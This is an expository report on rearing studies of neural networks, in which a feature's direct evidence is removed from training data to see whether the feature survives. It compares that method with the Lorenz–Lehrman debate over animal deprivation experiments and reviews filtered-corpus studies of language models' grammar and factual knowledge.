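# When a neural network develops a feature it was never shown: architectural prior or indirect generalization

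## What a rearing study on a neural network is

In a rearing study, researchers train a neural network from scratch on deliberately altered data to find out what a feature of the trained network depends on. In the simplest version, they delete every example of one thing from the training data, train a new network on the rest, and check whether the feature normally associated with those examples still develops. The method and its name come from experiments on young animals.

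Such a study is harder to interpret than to run, because a feature that develops without examples of it in the training data might come from the network's architecture or from related examples that stayed in the data. The difference matters to linguists, who disagree over how much grammar a child must be born with, and to vision scientists, who have a similar dispute about newborn animals.

### Networks and learners

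A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. An input, such as the pixel values of a photograph, passes through a series of layers, each made up of units (also called neurons). Each unit takes a weighted sum of the numbers it receives, applies a simple fixed function to that sum, and passes on the result, called its activation. The activations of the last layer are the network's output. An image classifier might output a probability for each of a thousand labels, and a language model outputs a probability for every possible next word.

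A network's architecture specifies how many layers it has, which units connect to which, and what operations they perform. A convolutional network, a common design for images, applies the same small filters at every position in the picture, so each unit in an early layer receives input from only one small patch. A transformer, the design behind most current language models, lets the computation at each word use information from other words in the text. The architecture determines which weights exist but not their values. Training starts from values that are usually random.

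Training then changes those numbers. The training objective is a formula that scores how badly the network does on an example from the training data, for instance by how low a probability it gave to the word that came next. The optimizer repeatedly adjusts all the weights slightly in a direction that lowers this score, and backpropagation calculates that direction. Nobody writes in a rule for recognising horses. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) observe in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that people specify how models learn but not what they learn.

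In this report, the learner is everything fixed before the data arrive: the architecture, initial weights, training objective and optimizer. Lee, Gujarathi and Wood (2021), in *Controlled-rearing studies of newborn chicks and deep neural networks*, trained convolutional networks with procedures that randomly cropped, mirrored and recoloured the training images. This recipe belongs to the learner, even though the altered copies look like extra data, because the researchers fixed it in advance. Two of their training objectives also rewarded the network for giving similar activations to different alterations of the same picture. A learner can therefore carry quite specific assumptions about the world, such as that a mirrored object is still the same object, that appear nowhere in its architecture.

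### Features and how to detect them

A feature is a property of the input that a network represents internally, such as "this patch contains stripes" or "the subject of this sentence is plural". Researchers disagree about what form this representation takes. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists four candidates in current use: a single neuron, a direction in the space of activations (a weighted combination of many units), an element of a dictionary that a second network has learned for describing the activations, and a component of a circuit, meaning a subnetwork that produces some behaviour. Barez and colleagues set a stricter condition that can apply to any of these. A feature's activation must both predict the presence of the concept and causally affect what the network does with it.

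The outcome of a rearing study always depends on the measure used to detect the feature. The oldest measure is a unit's selectivity. A researcher runs many inputs through the network, records one unit's activation each time, and checks whether it is high when the property is present and low when it is absent. However, many units are polysemantic, meaning they respond strongly to several apparently unrelated concepts. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, add that selectivity is sometimes a poor guide to how much a unit matters for the task. They also cite work on the prefrontal cortex in which experimenters excluded every individually selective cell and could still read information about the task from the remaining cells taken together. Failing to find a stripe unit in a retrained network therefore does not show that the information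 about stripes is gone.

A probe avoids that problem by using the activations of many units at once. Researchers freeze the network's weights and train the probe, a small classifier, on its activations. If the probe can distinguish striped inputs from plain ones, the activations contain that information. Lin (2025) warns in *Large Language Models as Psychological Simulators* that the network may not use the information a probe finds, and that a probe may fail even when the information is present because it is encoded in a format the probe can't detect.

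Probes pose a further problem in rearing studies, because training a zebra probe requires pictures of zebras, which the experimenter deliberately removed from the network's training data. Lee and colleagues addressed this by limiting what the probe was trained on. They trained each network on one object seen from a narrow range of angles, then trained the probe on ten, two or one of twelve such ranges and tested it on the others. With ten ranges, every self-supervised method they tried (methods that need no labels) did at least as well as newborn chicks. With two or one, they report results comparable to the chicks' only for the two methods that matched altered copies of an image. Some of the success with ten ranges therefore seems to have come from the probe.

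With language models, researchers often look only at behaviour. They present a minimal pair, two sentences that differ in one small respect that makes one of them ungrammatical. Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, give the example "Most adults who left Victoria noticed themselves", whose bad twin ends in "herself". The model assigns each sentence a probability, and the margin is

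m = log p(good sentence) − log p(bad sentence).

A positive margin counts as a correct answer, and the score is the share of pairs the model gets right, with chance at 50%. This measure takes little compute and needs no probe, but it only gives indirect evidence about the model's internal representation. A model that prefers "themselves" presumably represents something about which noun the pronoun refers to, but a model using a cruder cue that gave the same answers would get the same score.

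### The zebra experiment

In an invented example, a researcher trains a network on a million photographs, of which 2,000 show a zebra. She finds a stripe detector, a unit that responds to the striped coat of a zebra and hardly at all to the plain coat of a horse. To measure how well it separates the two, she pairs zebra and horse photographs that were not used in training and calculates the fraction of pairs in which the unit is more active for the zebra. The fraction is 0.96, compared with 0.5 for a unit that can't distinguish the two animals.

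Next she deletes the 2,000 zebra photographs. They have already affected the trained network's weights, so she trains a new network on the remaining 998,000 photographs, with the same architecture, initial weights, objective and optimizer. She then searches the whole new network with the same test pairs, because the detector may well appear in a different unit.

Some notation, which the later sections use throughout:

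- D is the full training data. It splits into E, the direct evidence (here the zebra photographs), and R, the remainder, so that D = E ∪ R with no overlap.
- A is the learner.
- s(A, D) is the feature score of the network that results from training A on D. The rearing study compares s(A, D) with s(A, R).

To draw a conclusion from the two scores, the researcher also needs the untrained network's score from the same search. A search that reports the best of 10,000 units will find one that beats 0.5 by luck, even in a network with random weights. Lee and colleagues included an untrained network among their baselines.

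She also needs to check the effect of losing data. Deleting E makes the training set smaller, and a network trained on less data may be worse at everything. The usual remedy is to delete an equally large random batch from the full training set instead, and retrain on what remains. Dai and colleagues, who removed 60,000 sentences at a time, matched each removed sentence with a random one of the same length and similar word frequency. They gave every retrained model the same initial weights, data order and settings as the model they compared it with, and did this with five sets of initial weights. Two networks may differ by chance, so s(A, R) is best averaged over several runs.

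Another question is whether E is really gone, since a zebra may stand in the background of a safari picture or appear on a poster behind somebody's desk. In *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026), the researchers first tried to remove certain facts from Persian training text by deleting each sentence that mentioned both the subject and the object of a fact, but the model still got many of the facts right in Persian. A broader deletion, keyed to the subject, removed 8.50% of the Persian text and lowered accuracy. Randomly deleting 7.79% left accuracy almost unchanged, so the drop came from which text they removed, not how much. In *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena*, Misra and Mahowald (2024) removed phrases like "a beautiful five days", checked their filter against hand-labelled examples and found that it caught 17 of 18.

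### Four kinds of evidence

Direct evidence for a feature consists of training examples that contain what the feature is about, while indirect evidence consists of examples that lack it but carry information about it. Whether an example is direct or indirect evidence depends on how the feature is defined, so a rearing study that defines its feature vaguely leaves it unclear what the study removed. If the feature is the striped coat of a zebra, a photograph of a striped shirt is indirect evidence. If the feature is stripes of any sort, the same photograph is direct evidence, and deleting the zebras leaves most of E in place.

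Linguists also distinguish positive evidence, which indicates that a form is possible in the language, from negative evidence, which indicates that it is not. *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* (Yang, Bisazza and colleagues, 2026) takes the resulting four-way classification from the linguist Lisa Pearl. Her guide *Poverty of the Stimulus Without Tears* (2021) explains to outsiders the debate over how children arrive at the right grammar from input that seems compatible with many wrong ones.

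Verbs provide a good illustration. English lets a speaker turn "the water is boiling" into "Dad boiled some water", but does not let anyone turn "the baby laughed" into "Mom laughed the baby". A child has to find out which verbs allow the change, and could in principle do so from any of these:

| | Positive | Negative |
|---|---|---|
| **Direct** | "Dad boiled some water" shows that *boil* allows it. | "We don't say 'Mom laughed the baby'" rules it out for *laugh*. |
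| **Indirect** | "Mom rolled the ball" shows that a similar verb allows it, which makes it likelier for *boil*. | "Mom made the baby laugh" uses a roundabout form where a shorter one would have done, which suggests that *laugh* forbids the shorter one. |

Children get little explicit correction, so the direct negative cell is nearly empty for them. Most rearing studies on language models delete direct positive evidence and ask whether indirect positive evidence can make up for it. Wang, Shi and Misra (2026), in *Disentangling Statistical Preemption from Entrenchment in Language Models' Avoidance of Overgeneralization*, tested indirect negative evidence instead. For each of six verbs, they trained one set of models without roundabout sentences like "Mom made the baby laugh" and another set without an equal number of other uses of the same verb. On the theory being tested, the roundabout sentences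 count against "Mom laughed the baby", so deleting them should make that sentence more probable. It became less probable, so the models seem to have treated the roundabout sentences as evidence for it. Whether an example is evidence, and in which direction, therefore depends partly on the learner.

### Where the method and its name come from

Researchers raised animals in restricted surroundings long before they ran similar studies on neural networks, and some early experiments used stripes. *Development of the Brain depends on the Visual Environment* (Blakemore and Cooper, 1970) opens with an experiment in which Hirsch and Spinelli reared kittens with vertical stripes before one eye and horizontal stripes before the other. Of 21 cells with elongated receptive fields (the region of the visual field to which a cell responds), all but one had an orientation that closely matched the pattern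 shown to its eye.

In a controlled-rearing study, the experimenter decides what a newborn animal experiences. Chicks suit the method because they can walk on their first day and need no parent in the pen. In one such experiment, chicks hatched in darkness and spent their first week with a single virtual object on a screen. Lee and colleagues rebuilt the experiment's pen in a video-game engine, recorded 10,000 images for each rearing condition from the viewpoint of an agent wandering around it, and trained networks on those images. Pandey, Lee and colleagues (2024) extended the comparison to transformers in *Parallel development of object recognition in newborn chicks and deep neural networks*.

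The term then spread to language research. Wang and colleagues credit it to Misra and Mahowald and to Frank (2023), *Openly accessible LLMs can help us to understand human cognition*. Lin likewise traces the approach to comparative psychology and its studies of chicks. The practice is older than the term in language research, since Misra and Mahowald list several studies from 2021 and 2022 that altered a model's training text. The approach is also called "filtered corpus training", which is the title of a chapter in Jumelet (2024), *Finding Structure in Language Models*.

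Most of these networks are small by present standards because each condition requires another training run, but the largest are getting bigger. In *LittleLearner*, Li, Zeller and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 5 billion weights on 88 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) chosen to exclude concepts, facts and vocabulary taught above fifth grade in American schools.

### Survival and loss

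The term "null result" is ambiguous in a rearing study. It could mean that the feature did not appear after the deletion, or that the deletion made no difference and the feature did appear. We call the first outcome loss and the second survival.

Survival means that the feature appears even though its direct evidence was removed, with s(A, R) close to s(A, D) and well above the untrained network's score. Loss means that the feature is absent or much weaker, and that the score drops clearly more than it does after a random deletion of the same size. In the zebra experiment, suppose the untrained network scores 0.62 and random deletion leaves the score at 0.96. Then a score of 0.93 after removing the zebras is survival, and 0.65 is loss. A score of 0.80 is between the two, and it is best to report the number itself.

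Neither word applies if the feature was missing to begin with. Wang and colleagues therefore checked, before deleting anything, that models trained on the full data preferred "made the baby laugh" to "laughed the baby".

Animal studies have found both survival and loss. In an example of survival, Wood, Ullman and colleagues (2024), in *Object permanence in newborn chicks is robust against opposing evidence*, reared chicks in a virtual world where no object ever passed in front of another. The chicks still succeeded on tests of whether they treat a hidden object as continuing to exist. *The Development of Object Recognition Requires Experience with the Surface Features* describes an example of loss, in chicks reared with a single virtual object that either had surfaces or was a bare line drawing. Recognition developed for the objects with surfaces but not for the line drawings.

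Losing the feature at least suggests that the deleted examples mattered, but its survival is harder to explain. Suppose the zebra network scores 0.93. No photograph in R shows a zebra, but R does contain tigers, striped shirts and pedestrian crossings, and A runs its small filters over the whole image, which might favour repeated edges whatever the photographs show. If the detector comes from the filters, it reflects an architectural prior, a tendency towards some features or solutions that comes from the architecture and exists before the network sees any training data. If it comes from the tigers and the shirts, it is a case of indirect generalization, the acquisition of a feature from indirect evidence alone. A high s(A, R) alone doesn't show whether A or R supplied the feature.

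## How biologists argued over deprivation experiments

Biologists faced the same ambiguity when they tried to separate innate behaviour from learned behaviour. Konrad Lorenz and Niko Tinbergen, who founded ethology (the study of animal behaviour as a product of evolution) around the time of the Second World War, relied on the deprivation experiment. A researcher raises an animal with no opportunity to learn a behaviour, then presents the stimulus that normally triggers it. *The Distinction Between Innate and Acquired Characteristics* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2009) gives the example of a songbird raised from the egg without hearing its own species. If it sang the usual song the following spring, the early ethologists called that song innate.

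In 1953 the American psychologist Daniel Lehrman published a critique of this reasoning. Leading figures from the rival schools met in Paris a year later, as Kohn (2024) recounts in *A Discussion on Instinct, Paris, 1954*, but they did not settle the matter. Lorenz was still answering Lehrman in 1965, and his answer contains the most careful version of the argument.

### Lorenz's argument

By the time he wrote *Evolution and Modification of Behavior* (1965), Lorenz was asking where an animal gets a particular piece of information about its surroundings, and no longer whether a whole behaviour is innate. His main example is the stickleback, a small fish whose males have red bellies and fight one another. A male that has never seen another male will still attack a dummy with a red underside.

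1. A behaviour that fits the animal's surroundings needs an explanation. Attacking things that are red underneath makes sense only where rivals are red underneath, and the match is very unlikely to be a coincidence.
2. Information about the surroundings can reach an animal by only two routes. Natural selection can build it into the genome over many generations, or the individual can pick it up during its own life.
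3. An experimenter can close the individual route for one piece of information, by raising the fish where nothing could convey to it that rivals are red underneath.
4. If the fish still fights the red dummy, the information must have come from the genome.
5. If the fish does not fight, nothing follows about where the information normally comes from.

"Information" has a narrow meaning here, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains with calluses. A woman's calluses reflect where her skin has rubbed, so the information in them came from her own life. Ostriches hatch with calluses at the pressure points of their legs, before anything has pressed there, so the information in those calluses must come from their ancestors.

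Under the narrow meaning, Lorenz can admit that the environment is involved in everything. His stickleback needs oxygen in the water, small crustaceans to eat, light, and detailed images on its retina, and without them it would never fight. But none of these could give it the information that a rival is red underneath. The experimenter therefore has to control only the experiences that could convey that fact. Browne stresses this point in *Konrad Lorenz on Instinct and Phylogenetic Information*, because isolating an animal from all experience would be impossible and useless. He also shows that the method can reveal differences between species. Males of many songbird species must hear adult males before they can sing correctly, but a male brown-headed cowbird can approximate its song fairly well without hearing an adult male.

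The last step makes the argument asymmetrical. *How Not to Identify Innate Behaviors* (Senchuk, 1986) quotes a passage in which Lorenz gives two reasons why a fish might not fight even though its genome contains the information. The experimenter may have accidentally withheld "building stones" that the animal needs to develop normally, or the test may lack the stimulus that releases the behaviour.

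Lorenz's book illustrates both. Cells in the retina deteriorate if the eye never receives a focused image, so a fish raised in murky water might fail to respond to a red belly because it can't see one properly. The turkey hen is an example of the missing stimulus. An inexperienced hen treats anything that moves in her nest as an enemy unless it makes the call of a turkey chick. A deaf hen kills her whole brood just after it hatches, while a hen that can hear will mother a stuffed animal with a loudspeaker inside. Someone who studied only deaf hens might conclude that maternal care has to be learned, even though the hens never received the signal for it.

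### How hard it is to withhold something

The conclusion depends on whether the experimenter really prevented the animal from learning the information individually, and Lorenz knew this was difficult. The animal can even learn it during the test. If the first dummy a stickleback meets is red underneath, the fish may have started out with only the information that rivals are red, and learned instantly from that dummy that the red is underneath. A researcher could guard against this by showing different inexperienced fish different first dummies, some with the red on top. The networks of Lee and colleagues posed a similar problem, because the probe that tested them also learned from examples.

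Irenäus Eibl-Eibesfeldt's study of nest-building rats, which Lorenz describes at length, illustrates another danger. Eibl-Eibesfeldt raised rats without any solid objects to handle, but noticed them making nest-building movements with their own tails, so he had to remove the tails as well. When he finally gave these rats nesting material, they ran out, grabbed it, carried it back, heaped it up and patted the inside smooth. Even in slow-motion film, these movements looked the same as those of normal rats.

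However, the rats did not build normally. When only two or three strips of paper lay flat on the floor, they made the patting movement in the air, about an inch above the paper. Experienced rats never did this, because they waited until the heap was high enough. The deprivation had left the individual movements intact but disrupted their order and timing. A researcher who scored "nest building" as a single item would have been misled whether they recorded it as surviving or lost.

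### Lehrman's objection

Lehrman thought the conclusion drawn from successful deprivation experiments was too strong. An animal raised in isolation is isolated only from particular things. If the behaviour appears anyway, the experiment has shown that those things are not needed for it. The behaviour may still depend on other experiences the animal had while growing up.

He supported this with studies of development, including Zing-Yang Kuo's work on chick embryos. A chick pecks soon after hatching, with no teacher and no practice outside the egg. Kuo suggested that the practice happens inside the egg, where the beating heart moves the embryo's head up and down. An ordinary isolation experiment would not detect this, because isolating a chick does not remove the effect of its own heartbeat.

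Lorenz at first replied sarcastically that if the heartbeat teaches the chick a movement that will suit seeds and insects it has never met, the egg must contain an "innate schoolmarm". Browne says more soberly that, on Kuo's account, pecking is useful only by a happy coincidence. But by 1965 Lorenz had realised that the objection also applied to him. Learning usually improves behaviour, and neither he nor his opponents had asked why. He concluded that evolution must have built teaching mechanisms into animals, and that he and his colleagues had neglected them.

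He also conceded that no complete behaviour is innate, since every behaviour needs an environment to develop in. Tinbergen went further and adopted Lehrman's view of the deprivation experiment. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he wrote in 1963 that its conclusion can only be put in negative terms, by stating which aspect of the environment had no influence.

The remaining disagreement is easiest to see in the notation of the zebra experiment. Let D be everything a stickleback would normally experience, E its encounters with red-bellied males, and R the rest. If a fish raised on R alone still fights, then E is unnecessary, provided the fish has R and the body it was born with. Lehrman and Tinbergen stop there. Lorenz also credits the genome, which requires the further premise that R contains nothing from which the fish could learn what a rival looks like. The experiment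 doesn't test this premise, which rests on what the researcher already knows about fish tanks.

Sometimes that knowledge is fairly good. Browne retells a case from the biologist Ernst Mayr, who described a population of sticklebacks on the Olympic Peninsula in Washington State whose males have been black for about 8,000 years. Given a choice between a black male and a red one, the black females chose the red one five times out of six. They could not have learned this preference from the males around them, and anything they did learn from those males should have favoured black. Lorenz's explanation, that they inherited the preference from ancestors whose mates were red, is persuasive. A follower of Lehrman would still ask whether the females had learned to approach something else red in the stream, such as food. That might lead to the same choice, and the choice of mates alone would not show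 which explanation was right.

### Senchuk's eggshell

The philosopher Dennis Senchuk tried to show that Lorenz's method can go wrong even when it is applied properly. He imagined a chick embryo that learns to peck at red spots on the inside of its eggshell. After hatching, it pecks at small red seeds because they look much like the spots. Lorenz could reply that this training must itself be a product of evolution, which would make the behaviour innate precisely because the chick is trained to perform it.

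Senchuk then supposes that the spots form only when the temperature outside the egg stays within a certain range. An experimenter who keeps a newly hatched chick away from all red objects, and then offers it a red seed, will see it peck and call the pecking innate. But the chick learned to peck from seeing the spots inside the egg, and that learning depended partly on the outside temperature. If the experimenter instead removes the spots before the embryo can see them, the hatched chick doesn't peck and the experiment doesn't show that anything is innate, so the result depends on when the deprivation begins.

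Senchuk considers avoiding the problem by saying that learning counts against innateness only if the animal learns from the thing its behaviour concerns, as when a chick hears its mother's song through the shell. The red spots are not seeds, and seeds don't cause them. But the same mild weather that produces the spots may also produce the seeds or red insects the chick will eat. The spots would then be a sign of the food and could prepare the chick for it, much as a picture of a tiger can prepare a student for tigers.

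Lorenz's side has a decent answer to this. His rule was that the experimenter must be sure nothing in the animal's surroundings could convey the information, and the spots do convey it. The test on the hatched chick therefore broke the rule, so its wrong verdict is no evidence against the rule. The example also contains two pieces of information. The temperature can indicate whether this is a season for red food, but evolution would have to make the spots the right size and colour to train a bird for seeds, and make the embryo peck at them. Real animals also combine information from these two sources. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes how the water flea *Daphnia pulex* grows defensive armour if it detects chemical traces of predators while it is developing. The flea gets the information that predators are about from the water, and its genome contains the instructions for armour.

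This answer preserves the logic but makes the method less useful. If a deprivation experiment is valid only when the animal could not have learned the behavior any other way, a researcher has to know in advance everything the animal could have learned from, including something as strange as a spotted eggshell. Senchuk argues that nobody can estimate how common such cases are, since deprivation experiments were supposed to show that. That seems too pessimistic, because a researcher who suspects the spots can remove them and see what happens. Biologists have done almost exactly this with real birds.

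### Ducklings and chicks

Ariew (1996), in *Innateness and Canalization*, recounts an example from Lorenz. Female mallards that grew up entirely among pintail ducks showed no sexual interest in pintail drakes, but began their own species' courtship when they first saw a mallard drake. The courtship seems to have developed without exposure to other mallards, but the ducks were not completely cut off from mallard features, because each could still see parts of herself and hear her own voice.

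The psychologist Gilbert Gottlieb found that hearing its own voice before hatching can strongly affect how a duckling responds to its mother's call. He worked with Peking ducks, a domestic form of the mallard. Newly hatched ducklings from an incubator, which had never heard a hen, preferred to approach a recording of a mallard hen over one of a chicken. By the usual standard, that made the preference innate. But ducklings begin to call in the egg, a few days before they hatch. Gottlieb operated on embryos so that they could not make a sound, and kept them where they could not hear other ducklings. After hatching, they did not reliably prefer the mallard.

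Gottlieb, who summarised this work in *Synthesizing Nature-Nurture* (1997), also identified which feature of their own calls the ducklings needed to hear. He played recordings of duckling calls to muted embryos. Recordings at the natural pace of about four notes a second, which is close to the pace of the hen's call, preserved the preference, but recordings slowed to about half that pace did not. The embryos therefore needed a particular rhythm rather than general stimulation of the ear.

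This result supports Lehrman's side of the argument. The incubator had removed the hen but left the duckling's own voice, a source of relevant experience that was easy to overlook because a duckling's peep sounds little like a hen. Muting the duckling as well changed the outcome. Yet Lorenz could reply that the duckling's genome built the voice. In his 1965 book he had already allowed that an embryo can use inherited information twice, first to grow a structure and then to learn by using it. On that reading, the rhythm of the hen's call is still inherited information, and the duckling obtains it by listening to itself. The muting experiment does rule out the simpler idea that the brain contains a finished template of the hen's call before the duckling hears anything.

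An experiment by Josh Wallman comes close to Senchuk's eggshell. In *A Minimal Visual Restriction Experiment* (1979), Wallman covered the feet of newly hatched chicks so that they could not see their toes, and later offered them mealworms. These chicks were less ready to pick up and eat the worms than chicks that had been able to see their feet. A chick's toes are small, thin, segmented and often moving, and seeing them seems to help prepare the bird to treat a worm as food. An experiment that only kept chicks away from worms would not have revealed this effect.

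Wallman's result also tests Lorenz's claim that nothing can be concluded when a deprived animal loses a behavior. One could call the sight of the toes a building stone, but a chick with covered feet can still see the floor, its food and everything else around it, so it is hard to believe that the covering damaged its vision in general. The narrower the deprivation, and the more the animal can still do, the less convincing it is to blame a failure on general harm.

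### Monkeys raised without faces

Two experiments on monkeys tested whether face perception develops without exposure to faces, and their results appear to conflict. For *Face Perception in Monkeys Reared with No Exposure to Faces* (2008), Yoichi Sugita separated infant Japanese macaques from other monkeys for six months to two years, during which masked keepers looked after them. He then showed them photographs before they had seen a real face. The monkeys preferred to look at faces rather than other objects, and they could tell individual human faces apart as well as individual monkey faces.

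Sugita next let each monkey see faces of only one species, human or monkey, for a month. Each monkey's ability to tell faces apart narrowed to the species it had seen, and it had trouble regaining that ability for the other species. The review *Face processing in animal models* takes the original preference as evidence of an innate response to faces in general, which survived the deprivation and which experience then adjusted.

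For *Seeing Faces Is Necessary for Face-Domain Formation*, Arcaro and colleagues (2017) raised three macaques for a year without letting them see a face. The keepers wore masks, and dividers blocked the infants' view of other monkeys in the room, though they could still hear and smell them. The team then scanned the infants' brains with functional magnetic resonance imaging, which measures activity through changes in blood flow. They found no face domains, which are patches of visual cortex that respond more strongly to faces than to other things.

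For comparison, *Development of the macaque face-patch system* reports repeated scans of four infant monkeys raised normally, with their mothers among other monkeys. Two were scanned from the age of ten days to more than two years. According to *A Whole-Brain Topographic Ontology*, a later review by members of the team that raised the monkeys without faces, monkeys have no face domains at birth but normally develop them. The deprived monkeys developed no face domains, but they did develop domains in the usual places for hands, bodies and scenes, all of which they had seen. Even after they began to see faces, their face-selective regions never became as strong as normal ones.

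The two experiments may be compatible, because Sugita measured behaviour, whereas the brain scans measured how the cortex is organised. A monkey without a patch of cortex devoted to faces might still tell faces apart using cells scattered among many others, or using some other part of the brain. Similarly, a network without a stripe unit may still contain information about stripes. If this difference fully explained the results, they would not conflict, because the monkeys would have kept the ability to tell faces apart but lost its usual location in the brain.

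But Arcaro and colleagues also recorded where their monkeys looked. Normally raised monkeys looked mostly at faces, even before face domains had appeared, while the deprived monkeys looked at hands instead. This conflicts with Sugita, who also measured where monkeys looked and found a preference for faces.

Several explanations are possible, and there isn't enough evidence to choose between them. Sugita's animals were Japanese macaques, while those in the brain-scanning study were rhesus macaques, and *Face processing in animal models* reports that the two species respond differently to the faces of other species. But the same review cites work on three-week-old rhesus macaques raised without faces that also supports a crude early representation of faces, so species probably isn't the full explanation. Perhaps the early preference in rhesus macaques fades if they see no faces. The pictures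 also differed. A monkey that has watched gloved or bare hands bring it milk for a year has good reason to look at hands when a picture contains both hands and faces, even if it might look at a face when shown one beside an unfamiliar object.

By Lorenz's rule, we should conclude from Sugita's monkeys that information about faces is in the genome, and conclude nothing from the missing face domains in the other study. But the brain scans deserve more weight than that. A year of unnatural rearing might well disturb the visual cortex, but that should have affected the domains for hands and bodies too, and it did not. The most natural reading is that a monkey has to see faces to form or keep its face domains. Experience might supply the information about what a face looks like, or it might only sustain something that would otherwise be lost.

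Sugita's result is also less simple than the rule implies. His monkeys never saw a face, but they lived in lit, furnished surroundings with many symmetrical objects and high-contrast patterns. Lehrman's question applies to them as much as to the ducklings.

### Two claims that network studies can test

The argument soon spread beyond animals. In the 1950s the linguist Noam Chomsky began to argue that children hear too little speech to work out the grammar of their language from it, and so must have innate knowledge of grammar. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy remarks that if he is right, every normal childhood is a deprivation experiment. Chomsky's argument then also depends on Lorenz's untested premise that nothing else in the child's experience could have supplied the missing information.

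Researchers can examine that premise far more directly in neural networks. Nobody can list everything a duckling hears in the egg, but a researcher can search every photograph or sentence that remains in R, then train another network from the same initial weights with something else removed. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2021) repeated the monkey experiment in this form in *The Face Module Emerged in a Deep Convolutional Neural Network*. They trained a network on images without faces and still found units selective for faces.

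Results like this one are relevant to two claims from the biologists' dispute. Lorenz held that we can learn something about where a feature comes from if it survives deprivation, but not if it is lost. Lehrman held that a feature's survival supports a conclusion only about what the experimenter withheld.

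## What follows when a feature survives

Suppose the zebra network still has a stripe detector after the researcher deletes every zebra photograph and retrains. One might conclude that the architecture supplies the detector. Written out in full, the argument for this has three premises:

1. The researcher removed all the direct evidence, so R contains no zebras.
2. The unit in the retrained network detects the same thing as the unit in the original network.
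3. The photographs in R carry no information about striped coats.

If all of these are true, the detector can't have come from the data, so it must have come from the learner. To credit the architecture in particular, the researcher would also have to rule out the initial weights, the objective and the optimizer. But without the premise that R is uninformative, the argument shows only that this learner didn't need the zebra photographs to develop the detector when it had the other photographs. Lehrman made the same objection to studies of animals raised in isolation.

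Even if the zebras were not necessary, the original network may still have used them. It could have built its detector from zebras, and the retrained network could have built its own from tigers.

Researchers rarely test whether R is uninformative, and in the zebra experiment it plainly isn't. To conclude that the feature survived because R contains indirect evidence for it, we would also need to know that the architecture alone would not have produced the feature from data with no information about it. If small filters tend to detect repeated edges whatever the photographs show, the detector would have appeared without the tigers.

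Facts about the world are a useful check on the first argument, because no architecture could contain a fact such as Warsaw being the capital of Poland. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, trained a language model on Wikipedia and noted which facts it knew. They then deleted every sentence that mentioned both halves of a known fact, such as Warsaw and Poland. They also deleted sentences that mentioned only one half, unless that name was too common. A model trained on the remaining text scored 17.3% on a test where the original scored 20.5% and random guessing would score well under 1%.

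That small drop makes the facts look more robust than they were. By Sindlinger and colleagues' figures, the original model knew about 660 of the 3,221 facts on the test. The retrained model lost 261 of these, partly offset by about 158 facts that the original had got wrong. They attribute such gains to the multiple-choice format, since a model that has hardly read about Warsaw is less likely to choose it as the capital of the Czech Republic, and so more likely to choose Prague. About 60% of the deleted facts therefore survived, and the architecture can't have supplied any of them. Some probably survived because the filter missed a sentence that used an unfamiliar form of a name, and others because the model could guess well from what it knew about related places and people.

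### Wikipedia with constructions removed

The best-known argument that a surviving feature was learned from indirect evidence comes from a study of grammar. In *Filtered Corpus Training (FiCT) Shows that Language Models Can Generalize*, Patil, Jumelet and colleagues (2024) took about three million sentences from English Wikipedia and wrote 15 filters, each of which removes one kind of construction. The filters rely on a program that labels the grammatical structure of each sentence. For each filter, the researchers trained new models on the remaining sentences and tested them on minimal pairs from BLiMP, a standard collection of 67 sets of 1,000 pairs each.

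The filters fall into six groups. The polarity items in the table are words such as "ever", which normally need a negative or similar context.

| Filters | Example of what a filter removes | Test pair (good / bad) | Related evidence that stays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject-verb agreement (3) | Subjects that contain a prepositional phrase | "A sketch of lights *doesn't* / *don't* appear" | The same phrases in objects |
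| Polarity items (3) | "ever" and similar words after "only" | "*Only* / *Even* Bill would ever complain" | "ever" after "not" and in questions |
| Quantifiers (2) | "at least" and "at most" in objects | "No man has revealed *more than* / *at least* 5 forks" | Nothing obvious |
| Reflexive pronouns (4) | Reflexives after a subject with a relative clause | "A lot of actresses that thought about Alice healed *themselves* / *herself*" | "Mary's brother hurt himself" |
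| Determiner-noun agreement (2) | "those" before an adjective and a noun | "Tracy praises those lucky *guys* / *guy*" | "those guys" |
| Passives (1) | Passives of the verbs in the test | "Jeffrey's sons are *insulted* / *smiled* by Tina" | Passives of other verbs |

The filters removed between 0.01% and 18.5% of the sentences. To keep differences in length from affecting the results, Patil and colleagues cut every version, including the unfiltered one, to 2.4 million sentences. They trained transformers and LSTMs, an older design that reads one word at a time and carries a running summary forward. Both had about 67 or 68 million weights. They trained each design on each of the 16 texts from five random starts, for a total of 160 models.

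Their main measure is the accuracy delta:

accΔ = accuracy after training on the filtered text − accuracy after training on the full text.

The change in accuracy from filtering is s(A, R) − s(A, D), where s is the share of minimal pairs the model gets right. On the pairs that each filter targeted, the average change was −4.62 percentage points for transformers and −5.41 for LSTMs. The filtered transformers got 68.8% of these pairs right and the filtered LSTMs 66.7%, while guessing would get 50%. The transformers therefore kept about four fifths of their advantage over chance, and the LSTMs about three quarters.

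Patil and colleagues conclude that the models generalized from indirect evidence. They can say what that evidence might be for most filters, but not for the one that removes "at least" and "at most". The feature survived that filter too, and they suggest that models may derive some generalizations by "highly indirect means". Dai and colleagues later described the study as establishing that indirect evidence must exist.

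This conclusion depends on the unstated premise that the architecture alone would not have been enough. Many researchers have taken something like it for granted. *On the proper role of linguistically-oriented deep net analysis in linguistic theorizing* (2021) quotes several examples from "otherwise excellent papers", including one that calls networks "unbiased learners" and another that calls them "linguistically uninformed". A network can lack built-in linguistic knowledge and still have a bias that happens to favour one grammatical rule over another.

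For English grammar, part of the premise holds. Nothing in an untrained transformer encodes that "lights" is plural or that "doesn't" goes with a singular subject, so the model must learn such facts from R. It is less clear where it gets the rule that the verb agrees with the main noun of the subject ("sketch") and not with the nearest noun ("lights"). A model could learn the words from the data but prefer this rule because of its architecture.

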